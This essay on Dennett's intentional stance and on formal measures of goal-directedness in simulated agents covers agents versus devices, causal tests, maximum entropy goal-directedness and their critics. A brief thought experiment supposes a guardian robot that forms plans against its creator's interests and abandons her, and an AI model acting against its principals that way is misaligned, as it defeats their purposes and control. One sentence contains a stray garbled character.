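From the intentional stance, she treats the program as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given what it can detect, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. She assumes that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. A rational player would see the trap, so she predicts that the program won't take the pawn with its queen.

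| Stance | What the player relies on | Prediction | What could upset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The state of the circuits and the laws of physics | The queen takes the pawn, if anyone could finish the calculation | A mistake about the circuits |
| Design | The program works as written | The queen takes the pawn | A breakdown |
| Intentional | The program wants to win and chooses well | The queen leaves the pawn | A breakdown or a weakness in the design |

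The intentional stance gives the wrong answer here because the program looks only one reply ahead. The player can repair her prediction by supposing that the program doesn't know what will happen after that. She can then correctly predict that it will fall for the same trap tomorrow. We do the same with people. If a colleague turns up for a cancelled meeting, we assume he missed the message before we consider whether he is irrational.

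The intentional stance may be an opponent's only way to predict a strong program's moves. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, gives the example of Lee Sedol's match against the Go program AlphaGo. Lee couldn't have predicted AlphaGo's moves from its code, so he had to ask what a rational opponent would do to win, even though, in Bridewell's view, nothing inside AlphaGo has the structure of a belief or a desire.

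### When the stance earns its place

We can easily find beliefs and desires that fit whatever a thing does. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, uses the lectern he is speaking from as an example. We could say the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, and so correctly predict that it will stay where it is. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that the problem is general. They prove that in their mathematical version of the stance, every system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, though perhaps only in a trivial way.

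Dennett excludes the lectern because we learn nothing new about it from the intentional stance. We already knew it would stay put and attributed desires to it to match. An intentional system's behaviour has to be "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the stance.

A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, of which Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. Specifying one move out of 35 takes log₂ 35, or about 5.1 bits of information, while specifying one out of six takes about 2.6. Over 40 moves, an observer who takes the intentional stance could therefore record the program's play in about 103 bits instead of 205. She would need extra bits for any foolish moves, and she would have to explain what makes a chess move sensible. That explanation might be long, but she could reuse it for any number of games. The lectern's behaviour can already be recorded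 as "it stayed put", so attributing beliefs to it would only lengthen the record.

Dennett argued in 1971 that the intentional stance should work where we have reason to think a system is well designed and can't practically use the other stances. He imagined explorers who find strange creatures on another planet. If the creatures evolved by natural selection, the explorers can find out what they need and what threatens them, attribute suitable beliefs and desires to them, and start predicting their behaviour. This reasoning is only as good as the assumption of good design, and Gould and Lewontin's warning about by-products applies to behaviour too.

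A more serious worry is that we may need the stance only because of our ignorance. Dennett discusses an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so clever that they could predict people's behaviour particle by particle. They would no more need to attribute beliefs to us than an engineer needs to attribute them to a thermostat. Would we have no beliefs from their point of view?

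Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, even by other brokers, would have had the same effect on the market, and the Martians have no reason to group them together. In another example, a woman answers the telephone and says, "You're coming home early? Within the hour? And bringing the boss to dinner?" She asks the caller to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her predicts that a car carrying two people and a bottle of wine will arrive within the hour. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating what happens at every junction on the way.

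Dennett says observers are free to take the stance or not, but how well it would work if they took it is an objective fact. This seems right, and it separates his view from the idea that purposes exist only in the observer's mind. His view also relies on the familiar idea of plasticity, which the eavesdropper notices and the Martian overlooks. If a road had been closed, the car would have arrived by another route.

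### What the thermostat believes

Dennett says a thermostat turns the boiler off when it comes to believe the room is warm enough. He knows this sounds ridiculous, but he doesn't think any sharp line separates the thermostat from us.

He first grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, for example that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Then he takes most of this back, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of boilers. With different connections, the same control box could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so the most the thermostat can believe is that something is too far one way or the other.

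Next he improves the device. He gives it an eye that recognizes people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that people can tell it they are cold. He adds some geography, so that it can conclude the weather is probably cold if it discovers it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its own fuel, finds the cheapest reliable supplier and checks the weather stripping. No single addition turns it into a believer, but each makes it harder to connect the device to a train and have it work. In the end its states are about heat, and about this room, because we can't think of anywhere else it would function.

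This account explains well how a system's states come to be about one thing and not another. It also explains why the homing torpedo's goal was so hard to specify. A circuit that balances two signals has so few connections to the world that "ship" and "noise" describe its target equally well. The account is less convincing as a reason for attributing any beliefs to the plain thermostat, because the plain thermostat lacks everything Dennett adds.

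The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many cues. If no single mechanical explanation covers all these cases and only these, the animal's desire for food unifies them in a way that chemistry can't. The thermostat in Winnipeg might pass this test, but the one on the wall fails because the bending of one metal strip explains why its switch closes every time.

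### A quarter in Panama

*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes an ordinary American soft-drink machine whose use changes, unlike that of chess programs and thermostats, which usually stays the same. The machine has a device that accepts quarters, which Dennett calls a "two-bitser" because "two bits" is slang for a quarter. When someone inserts a quarter, the device enters a physical state that he labels Q, and the customer gets a drink. Some worthless metal discs, or slugs, also put the device into state Q, and we then say that it has mistaken a slug for a quarter.

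Someone now moves the machine to Panama. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have a different design from the American quarter but the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal, because American mints struck them from the same stock. Standard machines can't distinguish them. When a customer puts in a quarter-balboa, the device enters the same physical state as before, and the customer gets a drink.

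Accepting a quarter-balboa would have been an error in the United States, where the coin counts as a slug. If the machine's job is now to accept quarter-balboas, it has worked correctly.

| What the machine accepts | If its job is to accept US quarters | If its job is to accept quarter-balboas |
|---|---|---|
| A US quarter | Correct | Error |
| A quarter-balboa | Error | Correct |
| A metal slug | Error | Error |

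Nothing inside the device changed on the journey, so a technician could take it apart and still not know which column applies. Watching it work wouldn't help either, because it accepts the same three things in both countries.

Dennett, like Millikan, answers that it depends on why the machine is there. If the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is a correct identification, even if nobody has reset its counter, which still shows more than a million American coins. If the machine arrived by mistake, its first acceptance is neither correct nor incorrect. It acquires its new function once someone notices how useful it is and puts it to use.

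Many real cases would be less clear. A dealer might buy a hundred of these machines for their refrigerators, intending to replace the coin mechanisms, and then forget. The machines accept quarter-balboas for months, and the customers and the dealer are content. On which day did accepting those coins stop being an error? Dennett thinks that when the evidence supports two answers equally well, no further fact would settle the matter.

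Panama's actual currency helps his case. US money circulates there alongside the balboa at the same value, so a real owner would probably be happy with either coin. The device could then be a detector of quarters and quarter-balboas, and accepting a US quarter would not be an error in either country. It could also be called a detector of discs of a certain size, weight and metal, and then accepting a slug of the right kind would not be an error either. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because adding another "or" to what a state means can turn any error into a success. Dennett stops the process by asking what the detector is useful for, and nobody buys a machine to collect discs.

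The same question arises for animals. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. The signal from its eye is wrong if it means "fly", but correct if it means "small dark thing moving", in which case the mistake comes later. Dennett would look to natural selection for an answer, as he looked to the owner of the drinks machine, and he expects some questions to remain unanswered there too. Another philosopher, Fred Dretske, hoped that learning could settle them by giving an internal state a definite function during an animal's lifetime. Jerry Fodor objected that training has no definite end after which the state's meaning is fixed and errors begin to count.

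The drinks machine shows that an artefact's present form and behaviour don't determine what it is for. This doesn't count against the historical accounts, and Dennett's own answer is historical when he appeals to why the owner chose the machine. There is no fact about what the dealer's machines are for, but this indeterminacy is quite limited. If somebody chose the machine for the local coin and it has stood in a Panamanian bus station for ten years, it is clearly not making a mistake every time it accepts one.

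### Bar codes and beliefs

If some questions about purpose have no answer, beliefs and goals may be only useful fictions. Critics had raised this objection since the 1970s, and *Real Patterns* (1991) is Dennett's fullest response to it.

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody can touch or remove, yet engineers use it to tell whether a crane will topple. He contrasts it with a point he invented, "Dennett's lost sock centre", which is the centre of the smallest sphere that could enclose every sock he has ever lost. This point is defined just as exactly, but it is useless. He thinks the centre of gravity deserves a place in science because it helps to represent real forces.

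Dennett's idea of a real pattern makes the comparison more precise. He prints six rectangles, each ten dots high and ninety wide. The same program made them all by printing alternating black and white bars with different amounts of random noise. In one rectangle the bars are almost perfect, and in another nothing is left of them. Sending a rectangle dot by dot takes 900 bits. According to Dennett, the data contain a real pattern if a more efficient description exists, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

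For the cleanest rectangle, one could describe the bars and then list the wrong dots. Giving a dot's position takes 10 bits, so if nine dots are wrong, the list takes only 90 bits. But with a quarter of the dots wrong, as in two of the rectangles, the list would take 225 × 10 = 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 needed to send every dot, even though the bars are still plainly visible. A更 efficient code can use the fact that each dot is three times as likely to be right as wrong, which reduces the total to about 730 bits. The pattern therefore passes Dennett's test, though not by the simplest method. When half the dots are wrong, no code based on the bars saves anything.

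A belief or goal is a pattern of this kind in behaviour. A chess program's desire to protect its queen is real if attributing it shortens the record of the program's games, even if no sentence in the program reads "protect the queen". Some observers may be unable to see the pattern. Expert chess players can glance at a position from a real game and recall it accurately, but do much worse when the same pieces are arranged at random. Novices find both kinds of position equally hard to recall.

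This is a good answer to the charge of fiction, because a false story about data doesn't usually make them shorter to transmit. But a real pattern isn't necessarily a pattern of belief or desire. The record of a cooling cup of tea is also highly compressible, yet an intentional description of the tea does no better than the alternatives. It would have to do better to support a claim about purposes.

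We also can't use compression to choose between goals that always go together, as aiming at ships and aiming at heat did for the self-aiming gun. Dennett accepts that two patterns can both be real, so he would not object to attributing both goals to the gun.

Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett is committed to realism and offers another criterion. A physical system really has a pattern if a short program is enough to interpret it faithfully as having that pattern. One could interpret a stone's vibrations as a game of chess, for example, but only with a list that matches each vibration to a move. The list would be as long as the game, so the chess would come from the list rather than the stone.

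### Triangles that seem to chase

People are very quick to see purpose. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 undergraduates a short silent film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a small circle moved around near a rectangle with a flap that opened and shut like a door. They asked the students only to write down what happened. All but one described the movements as the actions of living things, mostly people. These students typically saw the large triangle as a bully who fought the small one and chased the circle round a room. The other student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms.

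The students were partly right. Some of the purposes they saw came from Heider and Simmel, who had planned the scenes and moved the cardboard shapes themselves. A 2010 experiment by Tao Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Brian Scholl removed this complication. Small darts moved at random on a screen but always turned to point at a disc. Viewers had a strong impression that the darts were hunting the disc, although the disc had no effect on where they went. When the darts pointed at right angles to the disc, the impression largely disappeared.

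*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) connects Heider and Simmel's film with the "ELIZA effect". ELIZA was an early chatbot that used simple tricks with words, yet many users felt it understood them. Such findings show how little it takes for people to attribute a goal or a mind. They don't show that the attributions are always wrong, since the tendency that misleads us about darts may be useful with dogs.

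We can use the intentional stance to check first impressions. If the large triangle is chasing the circle, it should go round an obstacle. But if a viewer holds a ruler across the screen, the triangle passes straight behind it, because the film runs the same way whatever anyone does. So although the story about the bully fits everything in the film, we can't use it to predict anything outside the film.

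### A machine that looks up its answers

A film can't respond to its viewers, but a machine with enough stored responses could. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation that could be typed in an hour and kept those in which one party's contributions are sensible throughout. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and types the next one. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences and types the fourth, and it continues like this for the whole hour. The programmers can give the machine a personality by choosing the replies that one of their aunts would make.

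The judge can't tell the machine from the aunt because the machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type. Block nevertheless concluded that it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers, who worked them all out beforehand. If he is right, whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour, not only on the behaviour itself.

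Chess has a real counterpart on a smaller scale in endgame tables, which store the result of best play from every position with seven pieces or fewer, except those in which castling is still possible. To choose a move, a program looks up the positions it could reach and picks the best. Given a king and rook against a lone king, it forces checkmate from nearly any starting position. A player can predict it well by supposing that it wants to win and sees everything, even though it looks up each move instead of thinking ahead.

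*True Believers* doesn't discuss Block's machine, but its closing pages suggest a strong reply. Dennett points out that making a system slightly more versatile tends to increase its internal complexity enormously. Block's table is an extreme case. If the judge had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn, the machine would need 1,000 stored replies for her first sentence and a million for her second. By the seventeenth it would need 10⁵¹, more than the number of atoms in the earth. A brain manages much longer conversations with some billions of cells, so it must generate its answers from compact, reusable principles. Anything else of a manageable size that converses equally well must do the same. In the real world, then, rich and sensible behaviour is excellent evidence of the right kind of internal organization.

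Block can accept all this, because he was asking what intelligence is, not how to detect it, and for that his machine only has to be possible. The reply treats behaviour as evidence of something inside, which suggests that the thing inside is what matters. Yet Dennett also writes in *True Believers* that being predictable from the intentional stance is "all there is" to being a true believer. The table machine has beliefs by that standard, and also by the test from *Real Patterns*, since "it replies as the aunt would" is a far shorter description of its behaviour than the table.

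He could accept that conclusion and say that our intuitions about a machine larger than the earth aren't worth much. Alternatively, he could look at how much changes when someone alters the machine's insides. If the aunt comes to believe that her sister has moved to Leeds, she will change her answers to thousands of questions, about trains, birthday cards and the weather, whereas altering one entry in the table changes a single conversation. No part of the table functions as a belief. This is a convincing reason to deny that the machine believes anything about the sister, but it depends on the machine's structure, as Block wanted.

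A system may be able to have goals without being intelligent. The endgame program reaches checkmate from many starting points and against every defence, so it has both plasticity and persistence. It seems natural to say that checkmate is its goal, even if one agrees with Block that the program isn't intelligent. His example is therefore a stronger objection to a behavioural account of beliefs than to one of goals.

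### As-if purposes and real ones

John Searle thought the intentional stance confused two kinds of statement. When a man says "I am thirsty", he reports a real desire, which has what Searle called intrinsic intentionality. When he says "My lawn is thirsty", he means only that the lawn behaves in some ways as if it wanted water. Searle called this as-if intentionality. In his view the lawn has no desires at all, not even weak or primitive ones. Sentences and maps belong to a third category, because they really are about something but their meaning comes from the people who use them.

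Searle argued that if a useful description were enough to show that something has a mind, everything would have one, and water running downhill would be trying to reach the bottom. Dennett quotes an electrician who told him that lightning "always wants to find the best way to ground" but can be tricked into taking a worse one, which helped Dennett protect his water pump. Dennett could answer Searle that lightning is a poor intentional system, since taking the intentional stance helps us predict little about it that we couldn't predict as easily from physics.

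Searle's better argument is that only a creature with beliefs can take a stance, because taking one involves expecting things and wanting to predict them. If beliefs existed only when somebody took a stance towards them, the observer's own beliefs would need another observer, and so on without end. Dennett avoids this regress by holding that the stance reveals a pattern without creating it. The Martians would miss the pattern in the stockbroker's behaviour, but it would still be there. That answer works, but it doesn't satisfy Searle, who thinks thirst is a conscious state, not a pattern in how someone reaches for a glass.

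Dennett's best argument against a separate class of intrinsic purposes is another story from *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*. Someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century hibernates in a capsule. To keep the capsule safe for four hundred years, she builds it into a giant robot. The robot has to find energy, anticipate danger and decide when to cooperate with other robots on similar missions. She can't supervise it, so it must form its own plans, and some of them may be against her interests.

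A defender of intrinsic intentionality has to say that the robot's goals all derive from those of the person it protects. But Richard Dawkins popularised the view that our bodies are themselves survival machines, which evolved because they preserved genes. If existing to preserve something else makes the robot's purposes derivative, it seems to make ours derivative too. Dennett concludes that our purposes are no more original than those of the drinks machine, and that they can also be indeterminate.

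He admits that this sounds odd, because genes have no purposes, and it is hard to see how real purposes could come from metaphorical ones. Searle's defenders can use this to resist the comparison. The sleeper really wanted something and gave the robot a job, but nobody gave us one. Natural selection explains why we have brains, and our brains produce our desires, which needn't derive from anyone else's.

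This is a good defence of human purposes, but it makes the robot's harder to dismiss. If a process without intentions can build something that has purposes of its own, it isn't obvious why an engineer couldn't. Searle would reply that the engineer would have to reproduce whatever in brains causes conscious desires, and that clever behaviour doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that in 2250 the robot leaves the capsule in a ravine and carries on looking after itself. Calling this a malfunction means judging the robot by the sleeper's purpose, but asking what the robot is now trying to do would be a better way to predict where it will go next.

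## Simulated agents: measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Dennett argued that treating a system as rational helps us predict it. Three papers published between 2018 and 2024 proposed ways to measure how much it helps, and later work has built on or criticised them. The three papers' examples are mostly simulated creatures that move around a grid of squares. Researchers know everything such a creature can detect and can run it a thousand times from the same starting point, which they can't do with a real animal.

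Researchers study the simulated creature's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. A simulated mouse might have the policy "if the cheese is on the left, go left; if it is on the right, go right". A policy can also involve chance, so the mouse might go to the cheese side nine times out of ten. The common idea is that a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that assuming it pursues that outcome improves our predictions of what it does. Older work on "inverse reinforcement learning" looked for the goal that best explains a policy, but didn't settle whether the system was worth describing by a goal at all.

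### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A "device" reacts directly to its inputs, while an "agent" chooses whatever will best achieve some goal. A thrown stone is easier to explain as a device, because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain its parabolic path. They consider the thermostat a borderline case, since "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

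They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The observer begins by thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, then watches the triangle's path and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)].

Each probability on the right is an average over many possibilities. A device responds only to the kind of square in front of it and its own last move. There are 24 combinations, and the device can make one of four moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, devices that never act at random. The average also includes devices that sometimes act at random. An agent has one of the four balloons as its goal and makes the best move towards that balloon, except for an unknown fraction of mistakes.

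Suppose the triangle is already moving up and makes ten more moves straight up, towards a red balloon still some way ahead, with the other balloons behind it. If it wants the red balloon and its error rate is *ε*, the probability of ten correct moves is (1 − *ε*)¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over all error rates from 0 to 1. The observer gave the red balloon a probability of a quarter, so the path has a probability of about 1/44 if the triangle is an agent. For devices, Orseau and colleagues' formula gives 6/(11 × 12 × 13), or 1/286. The observer should now be about 87 per cent sure that the triangle is an agent.

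Their own results cover longer paths. The table gives the surprise of each path, −ln *p*, so a lower figure means a better explanation.

| Path | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 moves when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
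| Moves at random 100 times | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

The roundabout path is classified as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple device would have been unlikely to get there. The random path has a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device, but only because the observer has to choose between two poor explanations. Treating the four possible moves as equally likely would have given a surprise of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is lower than under either explanation. So a high probability of "device" can mean that the triangle reacts mechanically or just that it isn't pursuing a balloon.

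### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that looking at what a system does is not enough to tell whether it has a goal. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is perfect for reducing the flow of water, but it isn't trying to reduce it. They also point out that comparing agents with devices doesn't help when the behaviour is very simple. If a system makes a single choice between left and right, a description of its goal can't be much shorter than a record of the choice.

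Under this proposal, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese either by going right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when it isn't. The probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. An experimenter can then change the ice, the cheese or both:

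| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Cheese if it heads right | Cheese if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants cheese should switch to heading left in the second and third cases and go back to heading right in the fourth. To do this, it has to be able to learn about the changes, for instance by repeating the task many times. A mouse that always heads right will do as well as any other in the first case, but it won't adapt to the changes.

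The experimenter can also test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake by handing out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a series of such experiments will correctly identify every decision and every goal, but only under strong assumptions. For example, the agents must always respond optimally, and the experimenter must be able to alter every causal relationship in the system.

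This test excludes some things that people usually count as goal-directed. If someone replaced a room's heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching it on whenever the room was too cold, so by this definition the thermostat isn't an agent. A homing torpedo probably isn't one either. It turns when the ship turns, but if a mechanic reversed its rudder connections, it would steer away from the ship. The same applies to most simulated creatures whose policies stop changing after training.

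Kenton and colleagues reply that we should often include the process that created a system in what we test. The thermostat's designers would have wired it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together pass the test. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This resembles historical accounts of function, but here history matters because the adapting happened during design or training.

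### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The causal test gives only a yes or a no, and MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a measure that comes in degrees. They also objected that the test relies on the observer to label some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms", but doesn't define what a mechanism is. So the same mouse can pass or fail depending on how the observer draws the diagram.

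To measure how well a goal predicts a policy, we need to know what the goal predicts. A goal alone doesn't determine this, because a creature may pursue it well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every possible level of success. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the creature except how successful it is. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name "maximum entropy goal-directedness".) For a single choice, these policies have the form

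π<sub>β</sub>(*a*) = e<sup>β*U*(*a*)</sup> / Σ e<sup>β*U*(*b*)</sup>,

where *U*(*a*) is the utility that action *a* is expected to bring and the sum is over all the available actions *b*. The number β measures how reliably the creature pursues the goal. When β is 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best action.

The score is the improvement in prediction over a random guess, using the best value of β:

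MEG(π) = max<sub>β</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ln π<sub>β</sub>(*a*) − ln(1/*n*)],

where *n* is the number of available actions and E<sub>π</sub> is the average over what the creature really does. If it makes several decisions, their contributions add up.

Suppose a simulated mouse chooses between two sides and the cheese is equally likely to be on either. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse takes the cheese side 90 per cent of the time, the best β is ln 3, or about 1.10, because the formula then gives the cheese side a probability of 0.9. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325. For a random guess it is ln ½ = −0.693. The difference is about 0.37 nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

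| How often the mouse takes the cheese side | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| Always | ln 2, about 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% (random) | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| Never | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always takes it, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. This makes sense if the score is meant to measure how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental. For anyone who finds it odd, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the creature does worse than chance.

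The score also grows with the number of decisions and the number of options in each. A mouse that makes ten such choices correctly scores 6.9, and one that always picks the one right option out of four scores ln 4, or about 1.39. So scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated agent that crosses a windy grid without falling off a cliff. The best policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8 for that goal. When they enlarged the goal to two, three and four squares, the best policy scored 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. More policies do well on an easier goal, so doing well on it is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it.

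They then used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted each policy. The scores for these functions stayed between 32 and 36, whatever the size of the real goal. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than the one the researchers had rewarded. The search doesn't always find the best utility function. With one goal square, it found a function that scored 34.3, although the real goal scored 37.8.

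The measure can also pick out an intermediate goal instead of the final one. A theorem from the same paper shows that if an agent's decisions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the agent scores at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. A researcher therefore doesn't have to wait a week to detect that an agent is pursuing something. But the score alone can't distinguish a means from an end, a distinction the causal test was designed to make.

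### Several goals for the same policy

All these calculations assume that the observer knows what kind of world the creature is acting in. McGregor and colleagues drop this assumption and attribute beliefs and goals together. A theorist invents an environment that the system might believe it is in, which may differ from the real one, and picks an event in that environment to count as success. The theorist may attribute this belief and goal to the system if its policy maximises the probability that the event happens at least once in the invented environment.

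If a mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is, we could say that it wants cheese and believes the cheese is on the left, or that it wants to avoid cheese and believes the cheese is on the right. Both descriptions predict every move it makes. Maximum entropy goal-directedness would give this mouse a score of 0 for cheese, since in the real world it gets the cheese only half the time.

An experimenter could try to narrow the choice by letting the mouse see the cheese. If the mouse still went left when the cheese was clearly on the right, we might say it didn't want cheese, but only if we assumed it believed what it saw. McGregor and colleagues regard this freedom as a strength of their framework, because it makes precise the idea that an observer who takes the intentional stance still has choices about how to apply it.

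The attributed beliefs can also change when the system has learned nothing new. Suppose one of two boxes contains cheese, with a 60 per cent probability that it is the left one. The mouse has time to open both and succeeds if it opens the one with the cheese, but it can't sense whether it has succeeded. Its best policy is to open the left box and then the right. Opening the left box gives the mouse no information, so an ordinary belief would still be 60 per cent for the left, and opening the right would look like a mistake. The policy makes sense if we attribute to the mouse the belief that it has failed so far, and hence that the cheese is in the right box. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering" and prove that it always produces a permissible description of an ideal agent with unlimited memory.

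So the same behaviour may fit several combinations of belief and goal, and we can't attribute one without making assumptions about the other. The ambiguity is greater than when two goals always occur together, because even opposite goals, such as wanting the cheese and wanting to avoid it, can fit the same behaviour.

### Using the inside of a policy

One way to get more evidence is to look at how a policy works internally. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start by imagining two ways of producing a policy. We could pick one at random, or we could pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that does nearly as well as possible at earning that reward. Their measure is the ratio

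*G*(π) = P(π | found by pursuing a random reward) / P(π | picked at random).

If a policy is ten times as likely to come from the second procedure as from the first, its *G* is 10. In a stricter version, only a few states give any reward, so the policy has to plan further ahead.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for a large system, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate them from examples. They generated 10,000 random worlds, each with ten states and four actions. Half the policies were optimal for some reward and half were random. The optimal policies less often chose actions that left them in the same state, and this was the most useful clue for telling the two apart.

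They then applied the idea to a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on maths problems with feedback on every word or part of a word, and others with feedback on only one, picked at random from each text. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart from their internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. It could still do this when the researchers retrained the model on a different set of maths problems, and it placed copies with feedback on ten words between the two groups.

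This is reasonable evidence that the kind of feedback leaves a detectable trace in the model, but much weaker evidence about goals. Getting feedback on one random word is not much like pursuing a distant reward, so the classifier may have learned to recognise a training method that has little to do with planning. Xu and Rivera describe their results as preliminary and acknowledge they had no independent way to establish which systems were really goal-directed.

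### Which choices by the observer change the score

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that no such measure can be objective. In their view, a score shows how well a formal model fits a system, not whether the system has an underlying property of goal-directedness.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are less damaging to the 2024 definition than they suggest. In one, a mouse is in a grid without cheese, so wandering at random is as good a strategy as any other. They conclude that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. But MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard notice this and reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that situation, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but a tie at 0 means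 only that the behaviour provides no evidence of a goal. The real difficulty is that a mouse desperately searching an empty grid also scores 0. Similarly, under the 1943 definition there was no way to explain what a torpedo was looking for after the ship had sunk.

In another example, with two mice, each mouse's best move may depend on what the other will do, and working out the best strategies for both quickly becomes infeasible as the number of choices grows. This is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't make the measure subjective. An experimenter could also measure one mouse by pairing it with a particular opponent and treating that opponent as part of the environment.

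Their strongest point is about how we specify the goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now or just something to eat. If they are right, the score should depend on which goal we choose, and nobody can settle that choice by examining the mouse. We can check this with the two-option mouse, because its score is easy to recalculate.

| What the observer changes | Score before | Score after |
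|---|---|---|
| Multiplies all the utilities by ten, or adds a constant (mouse that always takes the cheese) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Also records which foot it starts with, whichever way it goes (same mouse) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Records the foot only when it goes towards the cheese (same mouse) | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Counts being on the left as the outcome instead of getting cheese (mouse that always goes left) | 0 | 0.69 |
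| Puts the cheese on the left in 90% of trials instead of half (same left-going mouse) | 0 | 0.37 |

MacDermott and colleagues designed their measure of goal-directedness so that the choice of units for utility doesn't affect the result, because with simpler methods, doubling the utility of cheese would make a mouse look more goal-directed. Recording an irrelevant detail for every action doesn't affect the result either.

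But if the observer records the foot only for moves towards the cheese, the mouse has three possible actions, and two of them lead to the cheese. A random choice would then succeed two times out of three, so the score of a mouse that always takes the cheese falls to ln 3 − ln 2, or about 0.41, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

How goal-directed a system seems depends on which outcome we treat as its goal and on the test conditions. If we say that the mouse that always goes left wants to be on the left, we can predict its movements perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues admit that any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if its own actions can count as the goal. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse also seems to want cheese, even though it ignores where the cheese is.

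The comparison between agents and devices is at least as sensitive to the observer's assumptions. The observer who saw the triangle move straight up was 87 per cent sure that it was an agent. If she had started by giving half of the total weight for devices to one that keeps going until something blocks its way, the same ten moves would have left her only about 4 per cent sure. Orseau and colleagues found a similar reversal with a triangle that set off for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation had a surprise of 64.5, while the agent explanation had a surprise of 92.1 if agents could never change their goals but only 30.3 if they could. They accept this dependence on assumptions and call their definition of agency "relative".

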